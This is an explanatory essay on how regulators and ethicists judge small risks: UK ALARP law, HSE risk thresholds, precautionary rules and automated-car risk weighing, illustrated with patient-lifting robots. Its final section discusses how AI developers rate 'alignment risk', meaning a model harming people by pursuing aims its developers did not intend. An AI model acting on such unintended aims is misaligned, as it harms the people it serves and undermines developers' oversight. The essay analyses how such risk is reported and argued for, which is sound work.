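Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. According to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Court of Appeal held that the test involves weighing the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. The case also established the rule that those measures are required unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

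*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by the regulator HSE, divides risks of death into three regions. HSE normally treats a risk above one in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers, whatever the benefits, and sets the limit at one in 10,000 a year for the public when the risk is imposed on them. A risk below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Risks in between are tolerable if reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE describes these numbers as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

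At one in 5 million a year, the robots' risk is well within the broadly acceptable region. The duty to reduce risk still applies in that region, so its upper limit is not a de minimis threshold. HSE would not usually ask a company to do more there unless reasonably practicable measures were available, but the company must take such measures whether or not HSE asks. A manufacturer under this duty could not reject the $12 part merely because each patient's risk is small.

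The lower limit of the tolerable region mainly affects how much a company has to prove. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, calls for a case-specific demonstration if a risk is in the tolerable region. Below that region, a company may rely on codes, standards and established good practice if these are up to date and relevant. A robot manufacturer that followed every existing standard might therefore leave out a newly invented part without being asked why. If other manufacturers began to fit the part and a standard later included it, leaving it out would be much harder to defend.

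HSE defends the figure of one in a million by comparing it with the other risks people face, which add up to about a one in 100 chance of death a year, averaged over a lifetime. Its qualifications are more useful to the robots' manufacturer than the figure itself. HSE recognises that a low average risk is not always acceptable. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering tenants to save the cost of simple safety checks. It adds that a low risk to each person can still produce an unacceptable total, or fall unfairly on the young, the elderly or people who are particularly susceptible.

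HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident at a major industrial site intolerable if it could kill 50 or more people and is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 5 million people would have to happen less often than once in 500 million years. The bad software update, with a probability of one in 5 million a year, would be 100 times as likely as that limit allows, although each patient's risk from it is broadly acceptable. HSE warns that its limit may not be valid for very different kinds of risk, but even this rough comparison shows how much a regulator can miss by looking only at individual risks.

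The law does not set a factor for gross disproportion. The $40 part costs twice what its benefits are worth, so the standard requires it if the factor is three but not if it is one and a half. Some judges and officials think the law should not require gross disproportion. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the court in *Quantum v Baker* called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In 2025 an independent taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking what is proportionate instead. If that meant simply comparing costs and benefits, the manufacturer could leave out the $40 part.

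Ministers responded in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that they would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers. They also asked a panel to clarify what the industry should do about risks already below the broadly acceptable level. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but on 30 September Wangmo (2026) wrote in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the three regions.

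One of the ministers' arguments makes the common mistake of treating a small benefit as no benefit. The nuclear regulator aims to keep the public's yearly dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts, while the average person receives 2.6 from all sources. Ministers complain that this target leads to safety upgrades with "no health benefits". But they also keep the standard model of radiation risk, and if that model is correct, every extra dose matters and the upgrades have small benefits. Ministers may well be right that those benefits are not worth the cost, but they would have to compare the two to show it.

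### Precautionary principles

People often turn to precautionary principles when they do not trust the probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 also covers human health, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, and calls for examining all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

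Applied to the robots, the Rio version would support the $12 part even if engineers still disagreed about the fault. It would leave the $40 part undecided, because it does not specify what counts as cost-effective. Under the Wingspread version, the manufacturer would have to show that its robots are safe, but anyone applying that version would also have to consider the ten patients a year who die if nurses keep lifting by hand.

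Some philosophers turn precaution into a precise rule called maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case. Others prefer minimax regret, which looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative and chooses the option with the smallest gap. Suppose engineers know that the fault will kill either nobody or 30 people over ten years, but have no probabilities for the two outcomes. Fitting the $40 part costs $200 million either way. Leaving it out leads to either no loss or 30 deaths, valued at $300 million.

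Maximin requires the manufacturer to fit the part, because a certain loss of $200 million is better than a possible loss of $300 million from 30 deaths. Minimax regret requires leaving it out. If the manufacturer fits the part and the fault turns out to be harmless, it has wasted $200 million. If it leaves the part out and 30 people die, it is $100 million worse off than if it had fitted the part. With 100 possible deaths, the greatest regret from leaving the part out would be $800 million, so both rules would require fitting it.

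Maximin is a poor general rule, since it would make the manufacturer accept any certain loss to avoid a slightly greater possible one. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions: the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The decision whether to add a $12 or $40 part arguably meets the last three, because leaving it out saves little per patient and could result in a person's death. The first condition fails if the manufacturer knows that the fault rate is one in ten billion, and it can then compare costs and benefits.

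Stefánsson (2019) raises a more general objection in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proving that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. If the manufacturer refused to accept even a slightly greater chance of every robot failing at once, whatever the benefit, it could never install a software update, because any update might contain a disastrous bug. This would rule out even an update that would prevent several deaths.

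Stefánsson allows that someone who thinks his conditions are requirements of rationality may conclude that the principle is irrational, while a defender may reject one of the conditions or use the principle only in some situations. Using it only in some situations fits the robots best. Precaution is a good reason to release updates in stages, but refusing them all would be hard to justify.

### Risk management in automated cars

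Goodall argues that automated driving needs the same kind of weighing because driving constantly involves small choices about risk, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian or how closely to follow another car. Once engineers write these choices into software, any imbalance in the risks will eventually cause additional crashes. Journalists often discuss the ethics of self-driving cars through versions of the trolley problem, in which a car must kill either a child in the road or its own passenger. Critics reply that such dilemmas are so improbable that engineers need not think about ethics. Goodall agrees that most drivers will never face one, but his argument is about the risks of routine driving.

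His main example is a Google patent in which an automated car has stopped behind a truck that hides a traffic light. The car could move left to see the light, but this carries several small risks. The patent multiplies a score for how bad each event would be by its probability:

| Event | Score | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car hits it from behind in the left lane | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
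| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| It loses the view from its present camera position | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a cut-off would be unwise here. A threshold of one in 10,000 would exclude the risk to the pedestrian from the calculation but keep the loss of a camera view, which is far more likely and trivial by comparison.

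Goodall thinks this method has practical advantages over fixed rules. Investigators can examine the calculation after a crash, and engineers can adjust it when they learn that a probability was wrong. The method also always recommends an action. A car with a fixed rule to avoid hitting other vehicles whenever possible might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing one, even though braking would almost certainly lead to a much milder collision. However, investigators benefit only if the machine uses a calculation they can read, and a learned controller may not.

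Goodall also accepts that adding up risks can be unfair. A car driving between a truck and a small car might move towards the small car because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, this would shift crashes from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars without anyone's consent. If poorer people tend to own the smaller cars, they would bear more of the danger. Goodall therefore recommends a list of questions from Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they have any say, and whether the decision-maker profits from their exposure. In the robots' case, the manufacturer saves money by leaving out the part while patients bear the risk, so the manufacturer should at least tell patients about the choice.

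Goodall's other suggestion is harder to apply. He thinks the value of preventing a death should rise steeply as the death becomes more likely, since people spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of anonymous deaths. The value would then be low if the manufacturer considered the tiny risk to each patient, but high if it considered the near certainty of a death somewhere in the fleet. It would have to choose between these descriptions before it could value the part, so using the same value for both is simpler.

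### How AI developers describe small risks

Developers of advanced AI systems often describe a risk in words. Anthropic publishes system cards, which report how it tested a new model and what it found. In June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's "alignment risk" as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Alignment risk is broadly the risk that a model causes harm by acting on aims its developers did not intend. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and said Anthropic had also rated another model, Claude Fable 5, as very low risk. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi gives the rating for Opus 5 as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

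These comparisons show that a risk can rise while its rating stays the same. Suppose "very low" covered every probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. A developer could start near the bottom of that range and release six more models, each twice as risky as the last, without changing the rating. If the rating later changed from "very low" to "low", readers would know that the risk had increased but not by how much.

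American aviation guidance avoids some of this vagueness by defining its terms with numbers. AI developers would find it much harder to put a number on the chance that a model pursues the wrong aims, because they have far less experience of such failures than aircraft manufacturers have of broken parts. Inventing a number could be worse than describing the risk honestly in words. But developers can still explain what evidence supports their rating, what result would change it, and what they would do if it changed.

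A developer that rates a risk "very low" is claiming that the risk is small, and must withdraw that claim if the evidence counts against it. The rating does not show that the developer has done enough to reduce the risk. Under the British standard, a company must reduce even a broadly acceptable risk if it can do so at reasonable cost. Someone judging a developer by that standard would ask which further precautions it considered and why it rejected them.

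A safety case is one way to provide that information. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. They consider how AI developers could use safety cases, which safety-critical industries have relied on for much longer. But the UK government complains that nuclear safety cases have become excessively detailed and serve mainly to satisfy regulators. It wants short, practical documents that the operators themselves understand.

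For the lifting robots, a short safety case could state the estimated failure rate and the evidence for it, how many deaths probably go untraced, and which patients face the greatest risk. If the manufacturer had left out the $40 part, the safety case would also have to explain why. A reader who thought preventing a death was worth more than $20 million, or who noticed that the calculation omitted half the deaths, could then see where to disagree.
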